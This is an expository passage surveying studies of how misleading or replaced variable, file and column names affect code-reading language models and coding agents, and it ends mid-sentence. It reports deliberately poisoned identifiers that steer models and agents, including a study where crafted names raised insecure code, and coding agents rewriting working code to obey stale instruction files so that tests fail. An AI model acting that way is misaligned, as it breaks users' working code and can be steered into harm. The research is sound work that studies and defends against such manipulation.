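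Horowitz (2012), another contributor to the mailing list, argued that programs could avoid the curl mistake by not setting the options at all, because curl's defaults were secure. Leaving the defaults alone would have prevented Amazon's mistake. Georgiev and colleagues instead advise programmers to set security options explicitly, because defaults differ between libraries and can change. Before version 7.10, for example, curl didn't check certificates by default. Setting VERIFYPEER to `true` and VERIFYHOST to 2 avoids both problems, but the programmer has to know that the two options work differently.

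Georgiev and colleagues would also like libraries to describe the consequences of a setting. Instead of referring to hostname verification, an option could be worded, "Anyone can impersonate the server. Ok or not?" This would warn programmers of the risk before they set the option to `true`.

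## Language models reading code with removed and misleading names

Researchers test language models in much the same way as Avidan and Feitelson tested programmers, by showing them the same code with different names. The tests are easier to run on models. A researcher can use hundreds of programs instead of six and ask each question in a new session, so the model carries nothing over from one version of a program to the next.

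Early results were poor. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, began each Python program with a line that swapped two of the language's standard functions, such as:

```
len, print = print, len
```

After this line, `print` returns the length of its argument and `len` displays its argument. The researchers compared two ways to finish the program, one that respected the swap and one that used the names in their usual senses. Every model whose probabilities they could measure gave the wrong version a higher probability. In some families, including GPT-3, the larger models favored it more strongly. GPT-4, which had to choose between the two versions, was right less than 4% of the time. Those models are several generations old, and hardly anybody swaps `len` and `print` in real code. Later tests use ordinary renaming, which is closer to the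 mistakes programmers leave behind.

### The same program under four sets of names

Shen and colleagues call their test Face/Off, because it changes a program's "face" but not its behaviour. They prepared each program in four versions:

- with its original names
- with similar names, which they chose with the help of a small language model
- with anonymous names such as func0 and var1
- with misleading names, which they took from another program chosen at random.

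The misleading names are ordinary names that suit a different program. The researchers renamed only what the code defined. They kept the names of outside functions because the code doesn't show what those functions do, so even the anonymous versions contain some clues.

The paper dates from September 2026, but its main models are GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all from 2024 or earlier. In one task, they had to decide whether a short description matched a piece of code. Half of the descriptions were correct and half belonged to something else. These are the percentages of right answers for three of the models:

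| Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |

A model that always answered "no" would score 50%, and most of the errors were incorrect "no" answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of the correct descriptions with the original names in the code, 59.5% with anonymous names and 39.2% with misleading names. It still rejected nearly all the wrong descriptions.

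The other tasks were to find the program that matched a description, to summarize a program in one sentence, and to finish a partly written function. Models did worst with misleading names in all three. The score for the search task is the average of 1/rank, so a model gets 1 for ranking the right program first and 0.5 for ranking it second. OpenAI's text-embedding-3 scored 0.91 with original names, 0.72 with anonymous ones and 0.47 with misleading ones.

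Finishing a function was the one task where anonymous names did little harm. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote working code for 86.2% of the functions with original names, 89.4% with anonymous names and 57.5% with misleading names. All four models did worse with similar names than with anonymous ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym can carry its own associations, but they haven't tested this.

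The summary scores deserve the least weight, because they measure how much wording a summary shares with one a person wrote. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 on code with its original names and 12.8 on code with misleading names. When the researchers shuffled every token of the original code into random order, the model scored 15.0, which is higher than its score on working code with misleading names.

### Choosing the description that the names suggest

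A lower score doesn't prove that a name misled anybody, since a model may simply miss the help that a good name gives. Shen and colleagues therefore offered each model two descriptions of the same code. One was correct, and the other belonged to the program that had supplied the misleading names. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
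| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |

GPT-4o-mini did exactly as well with anonymous names as with the original ones, so the rest of the code must have contained enough information to make the choice. The misleading version differs from the anonymous one only in its names, so the misleading names must have caused the fall to 76.11%. The effect is directional, because each extra error was a choice of the description that those names suggest. The model made about 24 errors in every 100 choices instead of one.

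However, a test with only two options can't distinguish a model that believes the names from one that is merely confused by them. A model that noticed the conflict and guessed would also pick the false description half the time. GPT-4o-mini would have scored about 76% if it had guessed in slightly under half of the cases and answered the rest correctly, and GPT-3.5-turbo's 52% is close to what pure guessing would give.

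Tasks without fixed options are more useful here, because a confused model is unlikely to arrive at the false meaning by chance. When the models summarized programs with misleading names, their summaries were closer to the description of the program the names came from than to an unrelated description. They were closer still to the correct description, so the models hadn't fully adopted the false meaning. But a summary can pick up the other program's vocabulary by repeating the names. Completed functions are better evidence, because the model has to write code that does something.

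### A function that counted instead of averaging

One of the functions calculates the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of some numbers from their own average. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have an average of 2.5. Their distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the answer is 1. GPT-3.5-turbo received the beginning of the function and had to write the rest:

```
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):
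    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

It finished this version correctly, and also the version with anonymous names. With misleading names, the same beginning looked like this:

```
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line still calculates an average, which isn't needed to count even numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo added three more lines. The first counts the even numbers and stores the result in `even_count`, overwriting the average. The next calculates how many numbers are odd, and the last returns the difference between the two counts. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the function returns 0 instead of 1. Only the names in the code it had received referred to odd or even numbers.

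In another version, the researchers swapped the names of the function and one of its variables, so the function was called `mean` and the variable holding the average was called `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo returned that variable immediately, as if it already held the mean absolute deviation.

The model had no description of the task, and a programmer who names a function `even_odd_count` presumably wants to count something, so the line with the average may have been the mistake. Michael's annual report had a similar ambiguity. But the paper's illustration of this case includes, as part of the input, an example call with the result 1.0, which gave the model another reason to doubt the name if the model saw it. Shen and colleagues picked the example from functions that the model had finished correctly under their original names, and they don't say how often the errors followed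 the names this closely.

### When one wrong name made little difference

In one test from the same study, misleading names hardly mattered. The models had to choose a variable's type from 15 options. The researchers selected 317 variables from 217 projects, and the nearby code was enough to determine each variable's type. For example, the line `total = []` creates a list, even though "total" sounds like a number. The researchers changed only that variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a real name that usually goes with a different type.

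| Model | Original | Placeholder | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

Replacing the original names changed accuracy by about 3 points at most, sometimes raising it, and none of these changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with placeholders, which was the only significant difference and the opposite of what the theory predicts.

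So even these older models generally used a nearby line if it settled the question, rather than relying on the name alone. A model asked whether TODAYS-365 holds text or a number would probably answer correctly, but it would be harder to determine how many days the report covers.

The comparison with the other tasks isn't quite fair, though. In the type test, the researchers changed only one name, while in the main tests they changed every name the code defined. This may partly explain the small effect. Most of the variables also had simple types, and the models were already close to their best on many of those.

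The effect probably also depends on which name is replaced. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single name before asking a model for a summary, the average score was lowest for the function's name (16.8) and higher for a parameter (18.5) or a local variable (19.0). The function's name appears only about once in the code, so the number of appearances can't explain why replacing it lowered the score most.

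### What a summary loses without names

Le and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, in October 2025. GPT-4o correctly summarized one program as the game Minesweeper when the names were intact. After the researchers removed the names, it described line by line how the program updated a grid and increased the numbers in neighbouring squares, but didn't mention a game.

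They used two collections of programs. ClassEval contains code like that in everyday applications, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests. The scores for summaries of a whole class or a contest solution, out of 100, were:

| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, names removed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
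| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

Removing names from contest solutions has little effect because few of those names are informative. The variable names are typically about two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval, and the method of calculation often reveals the code's purpose.

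GPT-4o marked all the summaries, including its own, so small differences between models may not mean much. The lower scores also may not show poor understanding, because a line-by-line account can be entirely accurate, and often only a program's names show its purpose. However, some models could recover more of the purpose from the code than others, since DeepSeek V3 lost 11 points and GPT-4o lost almost 29.

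### Predicting what a program returns

There is no such doubt if the question is what a program returns for a given input, because the names can't affect the answer. Le and colleagues put this question to the models for 37 complicated classes from ClassEval and 96 complicated contest solutions. As well as placeholders and misleading names, they tried names made of characters that look alike, and terms from unrelated fields such as medicine. The percentages of right answers for the contest solutions were:

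| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |

Every change of names lowered accuracy, but misleading names lowered it less than look-alike names did in all four models. The results on ClassEval were more mixed. Qwen3-Coder lost most with misleading names, falling from 92.6% to 83.7%, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 90.0% to 69.3% with look-alike names and only to 88.8% with misleading names.

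Look-alike names don't suggest anything false, so they presumably cause errors because the model mixes up two variables, much as a person would. The models were also prompted to work through the program step by step, which may have made names less likely to mislead them. Because the study counts only right answers, we can't tell whether the wrong ones matched what the names suggested.

Working step by step doesn't always help, though. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven small models on 20 short functions. One of the two strongest, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers, was right 63.8% of the time with original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading ones. The other, SmolLM3-3B, scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Both models did about as well with uninformative names as with the originals,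 but 10 to 12 points worse with misleading ones. Most of the other models scored too low with the original names for changing them to make much difference.

### Answers from memory

It's still odd that removing names makes it harder to predict a program's result. One explanation is that the models sometimes recalled the result instead of working it out. These collections of programs are public, along with their inputs and answers, so a model may have seen them in training.

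Le and colleagues checked this with new inputs that should change the answer. If a published example returns 7 and the new input should return 12, a model that answers 7 is probably recalling the program instead of tracing through it. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old answer for 9 contest solutions with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 3 with misleading ones. GPT-4o showed the same tendency, but DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer for a contest solution.

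The numbers are small, but they suggest that a familiar name can lead a model to recall a memorized answer. If so, some of the accuracy that models lose after renaming came from recall rather than understanding, and tests that compare original with renamed code overstate how much models need names to follow a program.

Memory may also explain the most dramatic result for a newer model. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the results of short Python functions, then replaced the names with ones that were common in popular projects but unlikely to fit. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8%. The accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, fell only from 97.2% to 93.9%, and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 99.2% to 98.4%.

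GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell when the names stayed the same, so the model may not depend heavily on names. It fell to 79.6% when the researchers changed the inputs, and to 76.2% when they kept both names and inputs and only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. The model seems to have done much better on the exact questions in the published test than on any variation of them. Spiess and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 Nano is less prone to this kind of overfitting, but they can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish how it made either model.

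Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 98% whether the researchers changed the names, the inputs or the prompt, so a good model can follow a short function almost regardless of its names. Whole repositories are a harder test because no model can trace every line. For newer models, there is only a hint from outside programming. *Benchmarking large language models for parameter-level structural identifiability classification* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 became more accurate and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed when generic symbols replaced descriptive names in equations about epidemics.

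### Looking inside the models

Results like these don't show how a name influences a model's answer. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, examined the internal workings of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. The names and comments agreed with the code in one version and conflicted with it in the other two. They created one conflict by changing a word, such as "even" to "odd", and the other by changing the code.

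The models often followed the misleading words when predicting results and when writing tests for the function. Errors in tests could be especially troublesome, because a test based on a wrong name will fail on the existing code and pass if the code is changed to match the name. The 45 functions don't show how often this happens in practice, since the researchers kept only examples that had produced a conflict in at least one model.

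To trace the influence, they copied part of a model's internal state from its reading of one version into its reading of another, and checked whether its preferred answer changed. If it did, that part of the state helped cause the answer. For predicted results, the influence began at the changed word or piece of code, passed through a few other positions and ended up near where the model produces its answer.

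A model may also hold information about what a variable does even when its name reveals nothing. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), researchers tried to read variables' roles from a model's internal state. With neutral names, the score was about 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was less than 0.02 below the score with the original names. The result doesn't show whether a model uses this information when a name is wrong.

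### Correct comments beside wrong names

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept misleading names when deobfuscating code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave it two JavaScript programs with deliberately wrong names. One draws a network diagram by making its points repel each other while springs hold linked points together, and the other finds a route across a grid. In the diagram program, the repelling force was named `attraction`, and the setting that slows the points down was named `amplification`.

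When the code was readable, Opus 4.6 corrected the wrong names in every test. For example, it noticed that the signs in a formula contradicted the name of a force. Each test was run only once, so we don't know how reliably it would do this. It was less careful about numbers. It kept 6.283 for 2π and just noted that the value was approximate.

Guzmán Lorenzo then scrambled the programs with a tool to make them hard to read, and asked Opus 4.6 to restore them. The wrong names reappeared in all 8 standard runs with the diagram program and all 5 with the route program. Yet the model had usually worked out what the code did. In 15 of the 17 runs he checked for this, it used a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or explanation. A comment such as "Repulsion force strength" could appear next to the name `attraction`.

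The model wasn't wrong about the program's behaviour, so this isn't quite a misreading, and it may not even be a mistake. Somebody restoring a damaged document would normally keep the author's words, including the wrong ones, and Guzmán Lorenzo accepts that a model could reasonably treat recovered names the same way. But whoever works on the restored program next may read the name `attraction` and skip the comment.

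Wrong names could survive uncorrected even when they were implausible, such as `combustion` for the repelling force and `invoice` for a method that estimates distance. But when all the replacements came from engineering, Opus 4.6 corrected them in all five runs. Perhaps it recognized that the names as a group came from another subject, but sets of names from finance and video games gave less consistent results.

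### Warnings, fresh starts and retraining

Guzmán Lorenzo tried three warnings about the names in the diagram program, but Opus 4.6 kept the wrong names in all nine runs, as it did in three runs without a warning. The mildest warning asked the model to verify the names, and the strongest said that somebody might have chosen them to deceive and told it to compare each one with the code. The model apparently didn't just ignore the warnings, since it took about 53 seconds on the prompts that asked for checks, compared with 37 on those that didn't.

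Changing the task worked much better. These are the results from five runs with each request:

| Request | Runs that kept `attraction` | Runs that kept `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the code | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 3 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 0 |

When asked to rewrite the code with correct names, Opus 4.6 added the correct names every time but often left the wrong ones in. When asked for a fresh implementation, it also dropped the wrong names in all five runs with the route program. The new programs kept the formulas, methods and settings that the author checked. So the model could name things correctly, and the request to restore the code seems to have made it less likely to do so.

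Rewriting code from scratch is also risky because it could lose behaviour that people depend on. Someone who rewrote Michael's report this way might well write 365.

The study is also narrow. All 192 main runs used the same two programs, and 183 used the same model. One person designed the tests, ran them and judged the comments knowing which names were wrong. A program did most of the scoring, and a second model agreed with it on 17 of 20 responses. The results are a good reason to try a fresh implementation, but they don't show how often it would work with other programs or models.

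Shen and colleagues had slightly more success with prompts on their older models. They showed the models examples of renamed code with correct answers, told them to replace every name with a placeholder before answering, or did both. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the best of these prompts raised the summary score for misleading names from 12.8 to around 14, closing roughly a fifth of the gap to the 18.8 scored with original names. The prompts hardly affected the scores for well-named code, so there is little downside to using them as a precaution.

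They also retrained three smaller models to write summaries, using either code with anonymous names or an equal mixture of original and anonymous code. This is how far the scores for misleading names were below those for original names:

| Model | Trained on original code | Trained on anonymous code | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 9.7 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| CodeT5 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
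| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

Training on anonymous code cut the gap by about half, but between a fifth and just over a third of that narrowing came from the models getting 1.0 to 1.8 points worse at summarizing well-named code. The mixture mostly avoided this loss and helped with anonymous names, but it helped much less with misleading ones, because practice on code without names doesn't teach a model to rely less on names when they are present.

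Hiding names from a model can be worthwhile for some jobs. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models recognize standard algorithms. With random names, the share of algorithms the models found fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, but a larger share of the matches they reported were correct. This may be because the name `sort` could no longer lead them to report one particular sorting algorithm when the method used another. Hiding names would be a poor choice for searches like the ones before 2000, where missing a date was worse than a false hit.

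## Coding agents in repositories whose names have been replaced

A repository, which holds all the files of a software project, is usually too big for a coding agent to read in full. The agent has to choose which files to open, and it chooses largely by their names. If it doubts a name, it can open the definition, search for every line that uses the name, or run the code. These checks might make names matter less to an agent than to a model tested on a single function, which can only read the code it is given.

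Researchers often use SWE-bench Verified to study how coding agents handle replaced names. It is a set of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from popular open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent gets an issue and the project's code from before programmers fixed that issue, and changes the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

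### Disguising a whole project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a system called SchrodingerRepo, which makes a project look unfamiliar without changing what it does. It has four levels, which the researchers can use separately or together:

- Level 1 rewords the issue.
- Level 2 replaces the project's own names, including those of files and folders.
- Level 3 reorders the functions and classes within a file.
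- Level 4 rewrites code near the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way.

Level 2 splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. In Django, a Python framework for building websites, a QuerySet is a collection of records from a database. If Query becomes Ledger and Set becomes Suite, QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, and Ledger also replaces Query in other names. The names of Python's own functions and of outside libraries stay the same.

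The files keep their real names, and a program translates names between the agent and the project. If the agent searches for LedgerSuite, the program searches for QuerySet and changes the names in the results before the agent sees them. It also translates the issue, so the issue uses the same names as the code the agent sees.

The researchers used mini-swe-agent, a simple agent that works through typed commands, and allowed it 250 actions per issue. They gave each issue three different disguises and averaged the results. With renaming alone, three models did as follows:

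| Model | Issues solved, original names | Issues solved, replaced names | Actions per issue | Input tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 20.5 → 33.5 | 178,000 → 468,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 11.3 → 14.9 | 66,000 → 137,000 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 → 98.1 | 1.05 million → 3.33 million |

Names still matter when a model can search, read and run code. With the names replaced, the three models solved 30 to 37 fewer of the 500 issues, a drop of 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. They still solved 83% to 92% as many as with the original names. The amount of text they read changed much more, more than doubling for all three.

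Renaming lowered scores more than any other level. Rewording the issue did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. Levels 3 and 4 lowered scores by between 0.8 and 3.4 points, but the researchers applied them only to the files or code that the correct fix changes, so the comparison with renaming isn't quite fair. With all four levels applied, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 points, GPT 5.1 lost 8.4, and DeepSeek lost 6.0, the same as with renaming alone.

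### From 37 actions to 217

One of the Django issues concerns fields with a fixed list of choices. If an order's status is stored as "S" for "Shipped", Django automatically creates a method called `get_status_display` that returns the full word. The bug was that Django overwrote any method the programmer had written with that name.

With the original names, the agent listed the project's files and searched Django's database code for methods matching `get_.*_display`. The search immediately led it to the right file, where it saw that Django added the method without checking whether one already existed. The fix was to add that check. The run took 37 actions.

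The disguised version had these names, where `%s` stands for the name of the field:

| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py` | `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` |
| `django/db/models/base.py` | `storage_engine/object_models/anchor.py` |
| `get_%s_display` | `render_%s_label` |

This time the agent listed all the Python files, explored the top-level folders, and searched the code and tests for anything to do with display. Even after finding the right method, it read the surrounding code, tests and configuration files, and set up a small program to reproduce the bug. It took 217 actions to submit the same patch.

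The agent could solve the problem without the familiar names, but it came fairly close to the limit of 250 actions. On a slightly harder issue, it might have run out of actions before finding the bug, even if it was on course to find it.

The new names may not explain all the extra work. Level 1 can also remove identifiers from an issue, and an agent without a method's name has less to search for. If the issue did mention `render_FOO_label`, the agent could have searched for it straight away. In that case, its advantage in the original version probably came from familiarity with Django's organisation and greater confidence when it found what it expected.

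### Exploring instead of recognizing

At all four levels, agents spent most of their extra actions exploring the repository. Moving through folders, searching, reading and running small experiments made up 83.6% of the extra actions for DeepSeek and 81.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rest were edits and tests. DeepSeek relied heavily on experiments, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes the facts an agent needs to make a correct change, such as what a function is called and what it requires. The agent can remember these facts from training or get them from the files and instructions in front of it. Renaming makes the remembered facts useless, so the agent has to find them again.

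Researchers asked seven models to update a program that used Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, without opening any files. Working from memory, the models usually passed 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed the library's functions, the usual score fell to 24, and nearly every run passed the same 24 tests. In a related experiment, models often went back to a library's old names or mixed old and new names in one file.

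The fall from 53 to 24 is far steeper than the one in SchrodingerRepo. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the difference is what we'd expect if exploration recovers most of the information lost through renaming. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested agents that could open files on renamed versions, but ran each agent only three times. Claude Code succeeded in none of its runs and Codex in two, but three runs each are too few to draw a conclusion.

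Chen and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more cope better with unfamiliar names. In a separate test with 144 questions about three projects, renaming lowered DeepSeek's score by only 0.45 points out of 100, while GPT-5.4-mini, which explores less, lost 3.95. GPT 5.1 fits the pattern less well. When the researchers replaced the names in the SWE-bench issues, GPT 5.1 took 63% more actions, about twice the increase for GPT-5.4-mini, but still lost slightly more points than GPT-5.4-mini did. With only three models, which differ in many other ways, it's hard to separate the effect of exploring from that of general ability.

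### Memorized names or understanding

As in the tests on single functions, renaming may have lowered scores partly by stopping models from recalling what they saw in training. But the new names may also be worse descriptions. LedgerSuite, for example, is a poor name for a collection of database records, and names like that would make the work harder even for somebody who had never seen Django.

There is good evidence that models remember these projects. Chen and colleagues showed each model issues piece by piece, without any code, and had experts look for details that the model couldn't have learned from the text so far. They found such details in more than 65% of the issues with every model. For more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memory, because a programmer who knows Django well could often guess which file contains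 a bug without having seen the fix.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some fixes or issue texts from memory. For one Django issue, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, a name the issue didn't specify, so an otherwise correct solution that used another name would have failed. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

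OpenAI examined 138 issues that one of its models often failed and judged that the tests for 35.5% of them were too strict about details like the name `edit_only`. An agent that doesn't recognize Django can't recall that name, so it may fail the tests with a change that works. Some of the 30 to 37 issues lost after renaming could be of this kind, and those failures would have little to do with how well the agent understood the code. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of these problems.

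One way to separate memory from understanding is to use issues that are too new for a model to remember. Chen and colleagues took 110 issues from SWE-rebench (2026), a benchmark that regularly adds new ones, all dating from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. They gave them to GPT-5.4-mini with and without the full disguise:

| | Original | All four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 17.27% | 17.27% |
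| Actions per issue | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Input tokens per issue | 144,000 | 175,000 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the same four levels had cut this model's score from 46.8% to 35.6% and increased its actions by 76%. Here the score didn't change and actions rose by 8%. If the new names were simply harder to work with, they should have caused trouble on these issues too. The result supports the view that the earlier score fell mainly because the model could no longer use what it had memorized, and that an agent working on unfamiliar problems doesn't depend much on the particular names.

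This result deserves as much attention as the drops on SWE-bench Verified, but it is a single low score from one model, which solved 19 of 110 issues (17.27%). If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as before, about a quarter, the model would have solved 14 or 15 issues instead of 19. When Mohammadi and colleagues repeated some of their tests under the same conditions, the outcome changed in 4.8% of cases, which would be about five issues out of 110. These changes can go in either direction and partly cancel out, and averaging several runs reduces their effect, but chance could still hide a difference of four or five issues.

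The issues that GPT-5.4-mini solved were also probably the easiest, and easy bugs may need little help from names. Scores on SWE-rebench's February 2026 leaderboard range from 33.3% to 65.3%, with the full-sized GPT-5.4 at 62.8%. Those scores come from different issues and a different agent setup, but they suggest that GPT-5.4-mini, at 17.27%, missed many issues that a stronger model could solve. Renaming might or might not stop a stronger model from solving some of those.

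The setup could also have kept both scores low. For some tasks, SWE-rebench now gives agents the names and descriptions of functions that the hidden tests use, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because it chose a different name. An agent without this information could fail those tasks whether or not the project's names had been replaced.

The models in the main experiment weren't the strongest available either. The best score in Chen and colleagues' study was 72.8%, while Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the benchmark with mini-swe-agent by September 2026. The higher score could reflect better understanding, better memory or both, and only a test with replaced names would begin to show which.

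Using memory isn't always cheating. Someone who asks an agent to fix Django benefits from what it remembers about Django. That memory doesn't help in a company's private code, so a score on famous projects may overstate how well the agent will work there.

### When a file's name no longer leads to its code

Agents also use file names to decide where to make a change. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 read only one file for over half of the issues it solved. Relying on file names works well if the name leads to the code that runs.

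One of their tests breaks that connection. They gave the file that needed fixing a meaningless name and put a folder with the old name in its place. In one Django example, the change looked like this:

```
Before
django/forms/forms.py            the real code

After
django/forms/forms/__init__.py   loads the real code
django/forms/flux_cinder_hh.py   the real code
```

Python treats the folder much like the old file, so the rest of the project works as before. The researchers also added decoys, copies of the real file with small differences such as a reversed condition. The program never runs the decoys, so an agent that edits one doesn't change what the program does.

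This change alone lowered the share of issues agents solved. Li and colleagues also combined it with two others: routing imports through a chain of forwarding files and moving fixed values into separate data files. With all three, the average share solved across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files agents read rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Because the 17-point fall reflects all three changes, we can't attribute all of it to file names.

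A separate task tested the file names more directly, though the other two changes remained in place. The researchers deleted the line that connected the folder to the real file and asked agents to restore it. An agent could find the right file by comparing the candidates with the rest of the project or by running them. The eight models succeeded 28.3% of the time on average, ranging from 3.5% for GPT-4.1 to 59.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The same models had averaged about 72% on the ordinary issues these tasks came from.

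Many of the failures seem to have happened because the agents didn't suspect that the project had been disguised. When the researchers told them it contained renamed files, decoys and forwarding folders, without identifying the right file, GPT-5's success rate on this task rose from 35.9% to 60.6% and DeepSeek's from 59.9% to 84.5%. This explanation was much more specific than the warnings that failed to make Claude Opus 4.6 correct wrong names in restored code, which may be why it worked better.

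Exploration didn't always help. In the disguised projects, agents opened more files but were also more likely to follow one search with another instead of making a change. Li and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. An agent first explored the project and wrote notes on which files did what, without fixing anything. An agent then used the notes to make the change. In the Django example, GPT-5 noted that the `forms` folder loads `flux_cinder_hh.py`.

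This improved results for all four models tested. But the instructions for the first stage also told the agent not to trust file names and to base its conclusions on running code. That advice may account for some of the improvement, so it is worth testing without the separate stages.

### Unfamiliar names and false ones

Replaced names differ from misleading ones. `LedgerSuite` is a slightly odd name for a collection of records, and `flux_cinder_hh.py` suggests nothing useful about its contents, so an agent has to look further. An agent that sees a plausible but wrong name, like TODAYS-365, might skip the extra exploration that helped many agents recover in these tests.

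There is less evidence on misleading names in agents' work. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six agents using the same model wrote code with a particular security weakness. The average rate was 6.6% when an existing file had neutral names, 11.8% when it had random names and 31.1% when it had deliberately chosen ones. The rate with the original names was zero, but only because the study selected files for which it was.

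Agents can also follow other misleading text in a repository, even when the correct code is available to them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI in projects where a file of instructions for agents contradicted the existing code. Only about 4% of the agents' choices matched the code, and adding one sentence raised this to 91%. Without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the instructions in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. An agent has more reason to obey an instruction than to believe a name, so we can't infer from these figures how often agents would follow a wrong name instead of the code.

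## Database columns whose names do not say what they hold

An agent that doubts a function's name can read the function's code, but a database column gives it less to check: a name, a type such as text or number, and stored values whose meaning may be unclear. Column names therefore matter a great deal in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language most databases use.

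Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give a small example. The question is "How many orders were placed in 2023?", and the database has a table called Orders with a column called year. The model should write:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

`COUNT(*)` counts rows and `WHERE` limits which rows it counts, so a model can translate "how many" into `COUNT` in any database. But it can match "orders" to the `Orders` table and "in 2023" to the `year` column only because somebody chose names that resemble the words in the question.

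The model usually receives the question, some instructions and the schema, which lists the tables and columns. Many systems first narrow the schema. According to *NL2SQLBench* (2026), some have the model reason step by step about which columns it needs, some discard irrelevant columns over several rounds, and others have the model write a rough query and keep only the tables and columns used in it. Any of these methods could drop the right column if its name resembles nothing in the question.

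Researchers mostly measure execution accuracy, which counts a model's query as right if its results match those of a reference query. A wrong query can match by luck, and the reference can also be wrong. Dave and colleagues cite expert audits that found errors in more than half of the questions examined from two popular benchmarks, so score differences of a point or two deserve some suspicion.

### A column called label

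Zhang, Miao and Wang (2026), in *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design*, describe a chemistry database with a table called molecule. Its column label contains + if a molecule is carcinogenic and - if it isn't. They asked a model how many compounds in the database "are identified as carcinogenic", and it wrote, in simplified form:

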